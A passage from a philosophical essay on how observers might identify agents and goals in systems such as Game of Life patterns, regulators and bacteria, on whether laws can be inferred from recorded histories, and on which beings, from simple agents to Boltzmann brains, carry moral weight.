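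Another appendix, on long programs, seems to supply the missing count but makes a similar mistake. It shows that at most about 2^(b − K(x)) programs of b bits print x. Given x, each has a probability of about 2^(K(x) − b). Multiplying the maximum number of programs by this probability gives a constant, so the count doesn't show that long programs are unlikely as a group. The appendix nevertheless states that their total probability halves with every extra bit.

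The latch shows that the total can stay large. In Ruffini's version, the latch responds to zeros, which the null regulator also sends, so there is no gap. Suppose instead that the world prints N zeros if the first signal is 1, and otherwise prints a string z of N bits. There is one such world for each z. Let R send 1 at every step.

- With R on, the record is all zeros. With R off, it is z, which for most z has a complexity of about N. The gap is therefore about N.
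- R is so simple that it can share at most a constant number of bits with any world.
- Describing a world of this kind together with R takes at most N + c bits, where c is a constant. Given the record of zeros, each pair therefore has a probability of at least 2^(−N − c).
- There are 2ᴺ of these worlds, and most have a gap of about N. Their total probability is at least about 2⁻ᶜ, however large N is.

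For Ruffini's conclusion to hold, this total would have to halve with each additional step. The conclusion still fails if we fix the exact complexity of the "off" record, because most strings z have complexities within a few bits of each other, so some single value still covers a substantial share of the worlds. A large gap makes each individual explanation with little shared information improbable, but it doesn't make it improbable that one of them is true.

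The same effect occurs outside the worlds with a latch, which may look artificial. Pulling the plug on a television full of static makes the picture much simpler, and whoever pulls the plug needn't know anything about the static. The rock in the pipe can also produce a large gap if the flow without it would have been turbulent.

Ruffini says that a regulator with a persistent gap behaves as if it were trying to make the record simple. He calls this a way of representing the regulator, not a claim about how it works. The sign of the gap can depend on the choice of record. A novelist makes a blank page far more complex, so the gap is negative if the record is the text on the page. The gap may well be positive if the record lists the differences between the page and the intended text, but then the observer must already know what the novelist intended to write.

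### Scrambling what a system knows

Switching a regulator off removes everything it does. A more selective intervention is to leave the system as it is and destroy only its information about its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, do this by swapping systems between environments:

- Rocks moved to different fields are no more likely to turn to dust within a year.
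- Hurricanes moved to other places with a warm ocean and cool air are about as intact an hour later.
- Birds that have hidden food and remember where it is are more likely to die within a year if someone moves them to unfamiliar forests.

A system and its environment start in states x and y with joint probability p(x, y). Scrambling replaces this with p(x) × p(y), which keeps the probabilities of the individual states but makes x and y independent. Both the original and scrambled cases then evolve under the same law until a chosen time. The value of the information is the system's viability at that time minus its viability in the scrambled case. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as the negative of the entropy of the system's state, because living things occupy very few of the arrangements open to their atoms, about one in 2^46,000,000 for the bacterium *E. coli* by one estimate.

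They also ask which part of the information matters. In a small simulation, food is in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows which place it is, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. It can eat from one place away, so if the food is in any of the middle three places, it can eat at once and doesn't need to know which. It only has to distinguish "far left", "near" and "far right". That takes

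2 × (1/5) × log₂ 5 + (3/5) × log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits

Scrambling all of the information raises the agent's entropy after five steps by about 22.1 bits, because an agent that misses the food for too long enters a disordered "death" state. About 41% of the information can be scrambled without raising the entropy, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert call only the remaining 59% or so semantic, meaning that it matters to the agent.

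A bird has its memory from the start, but a bacterium swimming towards food keeps acquiring new information. In cases like the bacterium's, the intervention leaves the starting states unchanged and scrambles the information that flows from the environment into the system at each step.

Unlike the experiment on the mouse, this method distinguishes seeking food from avoiding it. If a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away, its information has a negative value. The method can make this distinction because it assumes that the goal is to stay in existence, so it gives odd results for other goals. For example, if a honeybee detects an intruder, stings it and dies, the bee's information also has a negative value.

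Entropy is also an imperfect measure of staying in existence because, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge, a system can be predictable without being alive. A machine in Life that always fell apart and left a blank grid would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score. One could instead use the probability that the system is in one of its living states, but nobody can list those states even for a bacterium.

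### Drawing a face on a random grid

Another sign that a system has a goal is that it reaches the same result from many different starting points. Kenton and colleagues discuss a definition of this kind by Alex Flint, who calls something an optimising system if it reliably ends up in one of a few target arrangements. His control question applies the idea to the Game of Life.

A designer fills in a corner of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells on a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells, and then coin tosses decide all the other cells. The corner is one part in 10²⁰ of the grid. Is there a corner pattern that will make the whole grid look like a smiling face after 10⁶⁰ steps?

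No pattern can succeed every time. If the opposite corner happened to contain the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees and the rest of the grid were blank, the grid would keep this symmetry forever and could never become a face, which lacks it. The question therefore requires success with at least 99% of random fillings. A random filling is unlikely to contain a rival machine, because a machine able to compete would have to be far larger than 14 by 14 cells, and a random grid of this size probably contains only about ten copies of any given pattern of that size.

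The difficulty is that a random region of Life settles into small, scattered patterns that stay still or oscillate, which hobbyists call ash. Most machines in Life stop working if they hit anything, so the corner pattern would need a way to clear ash as it spread. Experiments in 2021 made it seem more likely that a pattern could do this, but didn't prove it.

On a much smaller grid, an observer could test a proposed pattern by rerunning the law with new random surroundings. If the pattern succeeded in all 300 runs, the observer could be fairly confident that it was reliable, because a pattern with a success rate of exactly 99% would do this less than one time in 20. A large effect isn't enough to show a goal, since an exploding star also transforms a region much bigger than itself. The control question therefore requires that some corner pattern could produce a shape chosen beforehand. The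 shape must also be one that wouldn't have appeared anyway, because almost any corner pattern would pass if the target were a grid covered in ash.

Flint hypothesizes that any pattern with this kind of control must perceive, think and act much as an AI would. One objection is that random surroundings are all alike in the ways that matter, so once a designer has found a method that clears ash, the pattern can repeat it without learning or planning. This seems right. Like the thermostat, the ash-clearing machine reliably produces a result that its designer wanted, but it would carry on in the same way if its actions stopped having that effect. An observer could test whether a pattern can do more than repeat a method by filling its surroundings with obstacles that the designer hadn't expected.

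### Who chooses the baseline?

An observer who has the complete law can carry out all of these tests by calculation, at least for small systems. Without the law, they need other things:

| Test | What it needs without the law | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Power to change how actions affect the world, and time for the system to learn | The variables, and which of them are mechanisms |
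| Ruffini | One run with the regulator and one without | The record, and what "off" means |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert | Many similar systems to swap between environments | The system's boundary, the measure of viability, the timescale and the starting probabilities |
| Control question | Many runs with different surroundings | The target, and how the surroundings vary |

Ruffini's test needs the least intervention, and a power cut could supply the "off" run without an experimenter. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a world prints a random bit whenever it receives a 0, and prints 0 whenever it receives a 1. Over 1,000 steps, a regulator that always sends 1 has a gap of about 1,000 bits if "off" means always sending 0, but no gap if "off" means always sending 1. Ruffini also recommends checking the result against a randomised regulator. Here, a regulator that tosses a coin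 at each step would leave a record of about 811 bits, so the gap would be about 811 bits. The world's law is the same in all three comparisons, and it doesn't determine which signal counts as "off".

The starting probabilities in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test have a similar effect. In their example, the swaps only move hurricanes to places with a warm ocean. If the swaps also included dust devils from the Sahara, some hurricanes would end up over sand and soon die out. The information that links hurricanes to warm water would then have a high value, although the hurricanes would be no different. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and starting probabilities that give the most semantic information, which might also locate agents automatically. Observers would then share a rule, but they would still have to agree on a measure of viability.

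We can measure a thermostat's effect on a room by switching it off, but there is more than one way to measure a beaver's effect on a stream. A biologist could remove the beaver, put it to sleep or replace it with another animal of the same size. The stream would behave differently in each case, so the choice depends on what the biologist wants to know about the beaver.

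## Can the law be worked out from the pattern?

Someone who knows the law that a stream obeys can calculate how it would have flowed without the beaver. A recording of the stream is enough only if it contains the information needed to work out the law first. If it does, the difference between having a recording and knowing the law matters much less than the earlier examples suggest.

### Filling in the table

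A Life-like law, meaning any law in the same family as Life, amounts to a table with 18 yes-or-no entries. An observer fills in an entry by finding a cell in the situation that entry covers and looking at its value one step later, which takes at least two successive states. A single state could be the starting state under any of the 262,144 laws.

| What the observer sees | Entries filled in | Laws left |
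|---|---|---|
| Any single state | 0 | 262,144 |
| A blank grid that stays blank | 1 | 131,072 |
| A lone glider for one step | 8 | 1,024 |
| A lone glider for two or more steps | 10 | 256 |
| A random grid of 100 by 100 cells for one step | 18 | 1 |

The glider's second step adds two entries, for dead and live cells with four live neighbours. After that, the glider only repeats its two shapes in different orientations, so watching it for longer never rules out any of the 256 remaining laws, which include HighLife.

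The random grid does much better. On 10,000 cells set by coin tosses, each of the 512 arrangements of a cell and its neighbours appears about 20 times, so even a live cell with eight live neighbours is almost certain to occur. The chance that any of the 512 is missing is below one in 100,000.

Many short runs from different starting states usually fill in more of the table than one long run. Once a random grid of Life has settled into ash, for example, recording it for longer adds no new cases.

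A single state can still support a guess about the law. To someone who knows what Life tends to leave behind, a grid scattered with blocks, blinkers and beehives looks like the result of a long run of Life. But these shapes behave identically under HighLife, so they don't help distinguish the two.

### The class of laws comes first

To work out the law from the random grid, the observer has to assume something about it, but the assumption can be weaker than that the law is Life-like. If a cell's next value can depend on the exact arrangement of the cell and its neighbours, and not just on how many are live, there are 2⁵¹², or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴, possible laws. One step of the random grid still leaves only one of them. A lone glider shows at most 89 of the 512 arrangements, so it leaves at least 2⁴²³ laws.

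If a cell's next value may depend on a 5 by 5 square of cells, that square has about 34 million possible arrangements. One step on a grid of 10,000 cells shows at most 10,000 of them. A random grid would have to contain about 600 million cells, on average, to show them all.

For some classes of laws, no recording is long enough to identify the law. A recording that fits B3/S23 also fits a law that matches B3/S23 until the recording ends and then changes. The observer has to assume that the law doesn't change, or at least that sudden changes are unlikely.

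An observer can also guess a law and test it. Suppose a camera records only every fourth state of a grid. Each cell then depends on 81 cells in the previous picture, which can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10²⁴ ways, too many to list in a table. But a computer can run each of the 262,144 Life-like laws for four steps from one picture and compare the result with the next.

Choosing the simplest law that fits does not settle the remaining cases from the recording alone, because which law is simplest depends on the notation. The usual notation lists the situations in which a cell will be live, and B3/S23 then has the shortest name of the 256 laws that fit the glider. If the notation instead listed the situations in which a cell will be dead, B3678/S0235678 would have the shortest name. The recording gives no reason to prefer either notation.

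### A short description without agents

The same point can be made in terms of compression. As with Dennett's chess-playing pattern, a program can print a whole history from the law, the starting state and the number of steps. Listing every state of a random grid of 100 by 100 cells over 1,000 steps takes about 10 million bits. The program needs 18 bits for the law, 10,000 for the starting state, about 20 for the number of steps and a constant amount for the instructions that run the law. A law that cuts a description to a thousandth of its length is very unlikely to fit by accident.

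Compression doesn't help identify the law behind the lone glider, because a program can use any of the 256 laws to print the same history, and each law takes 18 bits to specify.

The short program also contains no description of any agents. Even if the grid contained a machine that hunted gliders, the program would still consist of a rule, 10,000 starting values and the number 1,000. Adding a description of the machine's boundary and goal would make the program longer without making its output more accurate. An observer who searches for the shortest exact description of a history may therefore find its law without finding any agents.

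### Grouping pasts by what follows

Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since the late 1980s, comes closer to picking out things. Its central idea is to group all pasts that lead to the same predictions. Each group is called a causal state.

For example, suppose a lamp is always off in the step after it is on, and equally likely to be on or off in the step after it is off. It has infinitely many possible pasts but only two causal states, because the probabilities of what it does next depend only on whether it is on now. The lamp is on a third of the time. Identifying the causal state takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits when the lamp is on and log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits when it is off, since rarer states take more bits to identify.

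Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2005), in *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*, applied this idea to every cell at every step. In a cellular automaton with a single row of cells, influence travels at most one cell per step, so the relevant past of a cell X forms a triangle:

```
p p p p p p p      three steps earlier
. p p p p p .      two steps earlier
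. . p p p . .      one step earlier
. . . X . . .      the cell
```

The cells that X can influence form a similar triangle in the other direction. Two pasts l₁ and l₂ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | l₁) = P(future | l₂)

for every possible future. The program has to estimate these probabilities from the recording, as follows:

1. Record which futures followed each past, and how often.
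2. Take the pasts one at a time, in random order, and compare each with the groups formed so far.
3. Add the past to the first group whose futures don't differ significantly from its own, using a statistical test at the 5% level.
4. If there is no such group, start a new one.
5. Give each cell a score of −log₂ P, where P is the frequency of its causal state.

The team ran four rules from random starting states. Under rule 110, a regular background fills most of the picture, and small structures called particles travel through it much as gliders travel through empty space. The particles stood out clearly in the scores. The same program, unchanged, also detected the particles of rule 54, whose background and particles are completely different. Some of rule 54's particles are only slight shifts in the repeating background and are hard to see by eye. A filter that earlier researchers had designed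 by hand for rule 54 would give meaningless results on rule 110.

The scores show that rule 146 divides the row into regions with boundaries that move around, while rule 22 doesn't, although both rules produce patterns that look like noise.

This is impressive for a method that starts without the rule, but a high score mainly means that something is rare. As particles collide and disappear under rule 110, the background becomes more common and its score falls, while the scores of the surviving particles rise. So a particle's score depends on what happens elsewhere on the grid. One could get from scores to things by counting all neighbouring cells above some threshold as one thing, but Biehl warns that this would often merge all the highlighted structures.

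A structure can also score high without controlling its own movement. Shalizi and colleagues tested this with another filter, which changes a few cells, runs the rule again and measures how much of the later picture differs. The walls of rule 146 scored high for complexity but low on this test, because the regions on either side determine how they move. Under rule 110, the two filters' scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.014.

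Applying that second filter requires knowing the law or being able to intervene. Someone with only a recording of a lone glider couldn't apply it for even one step. One of the required changes makes a cell and all eight of its neighbours live, and the recording can't be used to determine whether the middle cell would survive.

### Laws as summaries

So far we have assumed that there is a law the observer might fail to find. Humeans such as David Lewis hold that there is no law beyond the history itself.

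In Lewis's theory, often called the best-system account, the laws are the axioms of whichever true summary of that history best balances simplicity and informativeness. For a grid that always follows B3/S23, a list of every cell's state at every step is complete but very long, while "every cell is live or dead" is short but nearly uninformative. B3/S23 is almost as short and, together with the starting state, implies every later state.

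This account faces the problem that arose with the two notations for Life-like laws. Chen illustrates it with an invented word, F, which applies to everything in the actual universe and to nothing else. "Everything is F" is very short and implies every fact. Lewis therefore allowed only summaries that use natural properties, such as mass and charge. He also worried that if people's standards decide which summary is best, the laws may depend on people, a problem he called ratbag idealism. If agency depends on the laws, it would also depend on those standards.

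On governing accounts, laws exist in addition to the history and explain it. In Chen's version, they limit which histories are possible. The same history can be compatible with different laws. Chen cites the example of a completely empty spacetime, which could obey either special relativity or Einstein's equation for gravity. A grid that is blank forever could obey any of 131,072 Life-like laws. A governing account therefore allows 131,072 different blank universes, while Lewis's account allows only one.

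The two accounts have different consequences for agents. For Lewis, the total history of a universe fixes its laws, so pattern and law are not opposed when the pattern is the whole history. The laws in turn help to fix what would have happened in other circumstances. Whether a wolf is chasing a sheep or only moving along the same path is therefore a fact about the total history, and two universes with the same history contain the same agents.

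On a governing account, even the total history may not be enough to work out the law. Chen describes a possible law that permits only the exact history that occurs. Under this law, the sheep couldn't have turned, and the law doesn't determine what the wolf would have done if the sheep had. Nobody inside the universe could tell from observation that this was the law.

Chen would reject such a law as too complicated. For the random grid that ran for 1,000 steps, the law would have to contain the starting state, so it would take about 10,000 bits to write down instead of 18. He treats the preference for simple laws as a basic principle that nothing else justifies.

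He also argues that Lewis's followers need the same principle. They say the whole history fixes the laws, but people have seen only a small part of the universe, in limited detail, and many different histories would fit what they have seen. So both sides have to infer the laws from the same incomplete evidence, even though they disagree about what a law is.

"Every step follows Life" is simpler than "every step follows either Life or HighLife", but it can't be more probable, because the second statement is true whenever the first is. Chen therefore holds that simplicity makes a statement more likely to be a *law*, not more likely to be true.

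One could also treat agency itself the way Lewis treats laws. *Hard Problems, Interpretive Concepts, and Humean Laws* proposes this for consciousness. Applied to agency, the proposal would count something as an agent if the best summary of the history mentions it. The glider hunter is a problem for this proposal, because the best exact summary doesn't mention the hunter. The proposal works only if the summary may trade some accuracy for less calculation, as in Dennett's example of the chess player.

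### Can a region have its own law?

On governing accounts, a local pattern isn't enough because the law isn't part of it.

On Lewis's view, the law depends partly on what happens in the rest of the universe. Suppose there is a glider in one corner of a huge grid. The law is HighLife if dead cells with six live neighbours come alive far away, and Life if they stay dead. The law determines whether a butterfly placed near the glider would have turned into a replicator. So what would have happened around the glider depends on events that never affected it.

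The philosopher John Hawthorne used a similar dependence to argue against Lewis's view. He thought that any exact duplicate of the region containing his body must have the same conscious life as he does, whatever surrounds it. But if his conscious life requires certain causes, and causes depend on distant events, a duplicate in different surroundings could lack that conscious life.

In *Humeans Aren't Out of Their Minds* (2007), Weatherson answers that a property can depend on the surroundings in general without depending on them in every case. Whether a house contains an uncle depends on who has children elsewhere. But any exact duplicate of the Earth's whole history contains uncles, because it contains their nephews and nieces too. Similarly, a large enough region might contain everything the causal relations within it depend on.

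He supports this with the example of a universe that joins two large regions with different regularities. He thinks it would be foolish to say that neither region has laws. The best summary would probably contain a law for each, of the form "in region r, L". He thinks that even a human body could have its own law, because it contains billions of billions of particles that interact systematically.

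The counts for Life-like laws give this reply some support. A region can reveal as little about the law as a lone glider or as much as a random grid, and a body is surely more like the grid. A region with a varied history could show every entry in the table. If local regularities count as laws, distant events would then not be needed to determine the law.

*Why Humean Causation is Extrinsic* argues that they don't always count. One problem is that particles constantly enter and leave a person's body, so in a duplicate of the body surrounded by nothing, particles would appear from nowhere and vanish at its edges. In Life, a local law could exclude the outermost cells. But real physics includes conservation of energy, which the isolated body would violate because its total energy would change.

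The other problem is that a global regularity may displace the local ones. Suppose billions of very different planets, including a copy of the Earth, surround an author who writes detailed stories in a notebook. Whatever she describes happens on one of the planets a second later. The paper argues that this single regularity would be the law, because it is far simpler than separate laws for all the planets. A bonfire on the copied Earth then wouldn't cause its smoke, because without the fire, the author would still have written about the smoke and it would have appeared. Similarly, if a dog's bowl had been somewhere else, the dog wouldn't have walked there instead unless the author had also written that.

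This example isn't quite decisive. The notebook law implies nothing about the copied Earth until someone reads the notebook. If a short law L also fits everything that happens there, adding "on this planet, L" makes the summary slightly longer but far more informative. The addition would shorten the description of the planet and of the notebook pages about it. The best summary might therefore contain both laws, and it isn't clear which would determine what the dog would have done.

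Even if Weatherson is right, a region needs a history before it can have its own law. A copy of the dog that existed for only an instant would have no history, so, like a single state of the grid, it couldn't show which states follow which.

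## What follows for which beings count morally?

The copied dog also raises the moral question of whether anything can be good or bad for something that exists only for an instant. The writer niplav (2023) remains unconvinced by preference utilitarianism partly because it is unclear where in the world preferences are and which physical structures have them. Oesterheld avoids listing agents by counting every pattern in his formula and using probabilities to distinguish a person from a random handful of cells.

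### A probability for every goal

The formula describes a goal as a utility function u, which gives each possible history of the world a number, with higher numbers for better histories. If x is a pattern that exists at step i, Bayes' rule gives each goal a probability:

P(u | x at i) = P(x at i | u) × P(u) / P(x at i)

A physical world contains the pattern but no separate fact about its "true" goal, so Oesterheld equates having a goal with suiting a purpose. In Oesterheld's formula, this depends on whether someone who wanted to achieve the goal as fully as possible would have chosen the pattern. This designer is imaginary, whereas Kenton and colleagues trace a thermostat's goal to the people who actually designed it.

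- P(x at i | u) is the chance that a roughly rational chooser who wants to maximise u would put x in those cells at step i. These chances add up to 1 over all the patterns that could fill the same cells. If many other patterns would serve u just as well, x therefore gets only a small share.
- P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at x. Oesterheld suggests Ray Solomonoff's version of Occam's razor, which is roughly 2^(−K(u)), so each extra bit in the goal's shortest description halves its probability. This counts against elaborate goals that someone has made up to fit x.
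- P(x at i) is the sum of P(x at i | u) × P(u) over all goals. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of the goals add up to 1.

The step i is included because identical patterns can exist at different times. Without i, identical patterns would all have the same goals, so a pattern couldn't care about its own happiness without caring equally about that of its later duplicates.

The welfare of x is the average of u(h) over all goals, weighted by their probabilities, where h is the actual history. Total welfare adds this up over all steps and patterns:

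Σᵢ Σₓ Σᵤ P(u | x at i) × u(h)

The sum covers every finite set of cells. Even a grid of 10 by 10 cells contains about 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns at each step, and most of them are arbitrary, such as half a glider and three distant dead cells. Oesterheld expects that for these meaningless patterns, most of the probability will go to constant utility functions, which assign every history the same number. A pattern with a constant utility function has no preference between histories, so it shouldn't affect which one is better.

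### Where the law enters

Oesterheld's formula implies that preferences depend on the law, though he doesn't discuss what would happen under a different one. A utility function ranks whole histories, but the imagined chooser can only set some cells at one step. The chooser has to apply the law to know which history will follow from that choice. P(x at i | u) therefore depends on the law even if P(u) does not.

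This example again uses the swap law, under which two cells, A and B, exchange values at every step, and the keep law, under which each cell keeps its value. The pattern is "A is 1 at step 0", and there are only three possible goals. "B on" is worth 1 if B is 1 at step 1 and 0 otherwise, "B off" is the reverse, and "don't care" is always worth 0. The chooser picks the value of A that better serves its goal nine times out of ten, and tosses a coin if A makes no difference.

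| Goal | P(u) | Chance of choosing A = 1 (swap) | Probability of goal (swap) | Chance of choosing A = 1 (keep) | Probability of goal (keep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B off | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Don't care | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Under the swap law, the pattern's welfare is 0.45 if B is on at step 1 and 0.05 if B is off. Under the keep law, its welfare is 0.25 either way. The cell is the same and has the same value under both laws, but what happens to B affects its welfare only under the swap law.

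The formula also depends on the law through h, because the law determines which history follows from the starting state, and so whether the pattern gets what it favours. But given the law, the formula assigns a pattern its preferences at the instant it exists, even if it has no past.

### Satisfied blank squares

Oesterheld lists several problems with his formula. No computer can evaluate it, because it includes Solomonoff's prior and sums over all possible goals. Applying it to the real world would require information about every particle. The sums are infinite, so they may diverge or depend on the order of the terms. He suggests comparing two histories by summing their differences term by term, but some pairs may still be incomparable. The scale of a utility function is also arbitrary, since u and 2u express the same preferences but 2u counts for twice as much.

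He also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total, and says this is difficult to check because the formula is incomputable. But a rough calculation for one kind of goal suggests the worry is justified.

Consider a blank square of 100 by 100 cells and the goal "these cells are dead at step i". Someone with this goal would almost certainly choose the blank pattern, and the goal takes at most a few hundred bits to describe. Someone who didn't care would choose at random among all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and would pick the blank one with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This goal is therefore at least 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as indifference.

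If the square contains coin tosses instead, the goal of having exactly those values takes about 10,000 bits to describe. Its low prior roughly cancels its perfect fit, so it ends up as probable as indifference, up to a constant factor. The complexity penalty keeps a goal tailored to the values from being far more probable than indifference, but doesn't rule it out.

On this reading, empty space is full of agents whose goal is to be empty, and that goal is satisfied. Oesterheld considers 0 to 1 a suitable range for utilities, and on that range an empty universe could score very well. One could exclude goals that a pattern satisfies merely by existing, but this would also exclude people's desire to exist. Oesterheld accepts that further work may lead to revising or abandoning the formula.

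### Degrees of moral weight

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, finds it less absurd that very simple things should count morally. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), he argues that consciousness has no threshold. He reasons that neuroscientists find only physical operations in a brain, and that these differ from operations elsewhere only in complexity. He calls any lawlike transition from one state to another a "computation", so on his view every physical process is a computation and has at least a trace of consciousness.

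Tomasik's claims about particular systems are modest. His *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) gives programs that learn from rewards a "very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance". *Do video game characters matter morally*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, compares human sentience to a boulder and that of today's game characters to a grain of sand. It also distinguishes between characters in *Super Mario Bros.* A Goomba walks until it hits something and turns round, much like a bouncing ball, while a Hammer Bro turns to face Mario and eventually chases him.

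Searle thinks this kind of view refutes itself. He argues that if there is no difference between really having goals and merely behaving as if one had them, then a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth. Tomasik accepts this conclusion but gives the stone's desire almost no moral weight.

Beings with very little moral weight can still dominate the total if there are enough of them. Tomasik's *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*, on Reducing Suffering, estimates that there are about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms in the observable universe and about 10¹⁰ humans. If an atom had more than 10⁻⁷⁰ times the sentience of a person, atoms would matter more in total. Tomasik suggests giving only a quarter of his efforts to the most speculative possibilities, including this one.

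Others extend moral standing to far fewer things. Neely ties it to having interests, such as an interest in being free of pain, and thinks it hard to see how anyone could harm or benefit a rock. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, agrees that nobody can rule out suffering in bacteria or in fundamental physics, and that common sense is a poor guide here, but still doubts that suffering exists at those levels. This doubt seems reasonable, because suffering can come in degrees without everything having some, just as driving skill comes in degrees but a steering wheel has none.

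### Does interpretation do all the work?

A stone falls whether or not anyone describes it as wanting to. If its moral weight depends on that description, the observer's choice of description may be all that determines whether the stone counts morally. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* identifies three choices an observer makes when treating part of the world as running an algorithm: where to draw its boundary, which inputs and outputs to consider, and what its states mean.

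On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik answers by using every interpretation at once. If c is the computation that a physical system p performs under interpretation i, V(c) is the moral value of that computation and w is the weight of the interpretation, then

value of p = Σᵢ w(p, i, c) × V(c)

The weights on the interpretations of any one system add up to 1. An interpretation gets more weight if it is simple, if the system follows it reliably, and if the system would also have followed it with other inputs. Tomasik says early drafts of Oesterheld's paper may have inspired some of this.

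He illustrates the point with an agent that receives the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111 for an action and keeps repeating it. The agent then receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and starts avoiding the action. Read as ordinary binary numbers, the later rewards are 15, 11 and 8, which are higher than the earlier 3, 6 and 7. Under a common convention in which a leading 1 marks a negative number, the later rewards are −1, −5 and −8. The second reading better explains why the agent starts avoiding the action. A list of the rewards alone wouldn't show whether the agent had done well or badly.

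Tomasik uses a similar argument against interpreting a wall as having a dog's mind. If we know a dog is thirsty, we can predict that it will go to its water bowl, but labeling certain molecules in a wall as thirst doesn't help us predict where they will go. He also points out that any large block of wood contains the shape of a table if one mentally carves it out, yet nobody concludes that tables have nothing to do with shape.

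This answers the charge that any interpretation is as good as any other, because how a system behaves constrains which ones fit. But the weights can still vary widely. One option he considers makes w proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the interpretation. Changing the universal computer used to measure K can then greatly change the relative weight of two interpretations. A shift of 233 bits in the difference between their complexities, about 29 characters of program text, changes it by a factor of 10⁷⁰, which was the threshold for hydrogen atoms. The same rule could also penalise the right interpretation of an encrypted mind for the length of its encryption key, although the key makes no difference to what the mind does.

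Weighting interpretations by how well they predict has a different drawback. Tomasik considers using Bayes' rule for this and suspects that, with enough data, the laws of physics would get the most weight. They predict everything the system does, but they don't refer to minds.

His view of consciousness raises a further difficulty, because he recommends calling a process conscious to whatever degree we feel moral concern for it. This is consistent, but it means that someone who wonders how much to care about an insect can't settle the question by first finding out how conscious it is. Learning about the insect's nervous system may change how much concern they feel, but the view offers no other guidance.

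### A frozen brain

Moral standing could be based on a thing's form, the process going on in it, or an interpretation of it. Imaginary brains are useful because they separate the three.

Suppose someone froze a brain so quickly that every molecule stayed in place, then kept it frozen for a century. If pain consists in the arrangement of a brain's parts, a person who was in pain at the moment of freezing would stay in pain for the whole century, which is very hard to believe. A defender of form could reply that in physics, a complete state includes how each particle is moving as well as where it is. Freezing stops most of that motion, so the frozen brain lacks the relevant form. But a defender who says this can no longer claim that a picture of the brain's structure is enough to tell whether someone is in pain.

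If process counts, the frozen brain feels nothing. Tomasik, who takes a similar view, says that a brain under general anaesthesia can't distribute information widely in the usual way, and so can't have complex thoughts. But the frozen brain may still have moral standing. If doctors could thaw and revive the person, destroying the brain would take away the rest of a life, and surgeons still have duties to unconscious patients. The process view is most plausible as an account of whether something is suffering now, and it needs to be combined with an account of what a being could go on to experience.

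An interpreter might argue that the frozen brain still contains a mind, because a program could read its connections and calculate what it would have thought next. The program would contain the rules by which neurons work but not the person's memories, so it would be much simpler than one that finds the same thoughts in a wall. Simplicity alone would therefore give this reading some weight, but reliability counts against it because the frozen brain doesn't go through any of the states the program calculates.

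Tomasik also points out that his wider conclusion would still hold if static form were what mattered, because arrangements that vaguely resemble conscious ones would exist throughout the physical world.

He gives screenshots and videos of games less weight than games in progress, because nothing behind the pixels computes how a character reacts. He imagines two films that match in every pixel, one of a real, painful death and the other of an actor enjoying himself. The images alone therefore can't determine whether they show real agony or a performance. A frozen brain preserves far more than a film does, but the example is a good reason not to value appearance for its own sake.

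### A brain that lasts an instant

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance from the random motion of particles. Suppose one appears in empty space and falls apart almost immediately. If for one instant its particles have exactly the positions and motions of those in a living person's brain, it has everything the frozen brain lacked except time.

If form counts, even with motion included, the Boltzmann brain has the same standing at that instant as the person. If process counts, its standing depends on how long it lasts. A nerve impulse takes about a thousandth of a second, so a brain that lasts a billionth of a second doesn't complete even one, while a brain that lasts a minute might have time for a thought. Tomasik mentions a related question from discussions of Boltzmann brains about how small a fluctuation can be and still count as sentient. On a view that allows degrees, neither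 size nor duration needs a sharp limit.

Oesterheld's formula gives no clear answer, because it doesn't specify what the imagined chooser knows about the rest of the world. A chooser who expected the brain to appear inside a healthy body would have good reasons to choose it, but one who knew it would appear in empty space would have no reason to choose it over another lump of matter, unless they wanted a brain there. The law is the same in both cases, so knowing the law isn't enough to determine the brain's preferences.

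Tomasik compares contrived interpretations to Boltzmann brains. He imagines the mapping from a wall to a mind as a set of arrows that move at random until they happen to pick out a brain, much as particles do when a Boltzmann brain forms. His intuition, which he says he hasn't worked out rigorously, is that the contrived reading of the wall should get a weight roughly equal to the probability that a Boltzmann brain forms there per unit of time. Walls would then have negligible moral weight, but the comparison doesn't settle how much weight a Boltzmann brain has once it has formed.

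This matters for utilitarians because, in some cosmological theories, fluctuations in empty space continue almost forever, long after all ordinary life has ended. If even the smallest and briefest of them had any moral weight, together they would outweigh everything else. Tomasik notes that Sean Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2014 that such fluctuations don't really happen in undisturbed empty space. A view on which a mind needs time to do something excludes the briefest fluctuations without relying on that proposal, but it doesn't exclude chance brains that last for a minute.

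### Wanting without feeling

Whether the brief brain has goals and whether it feels anything are separate questions. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference that p as satisfied if and only if p is true, so the subject doesn't have to know that p is true or feel fulfilled. For example, a sailor's preference that her daughter be safe is satisfied if the daughter is safe, even if the sailor never finds out.

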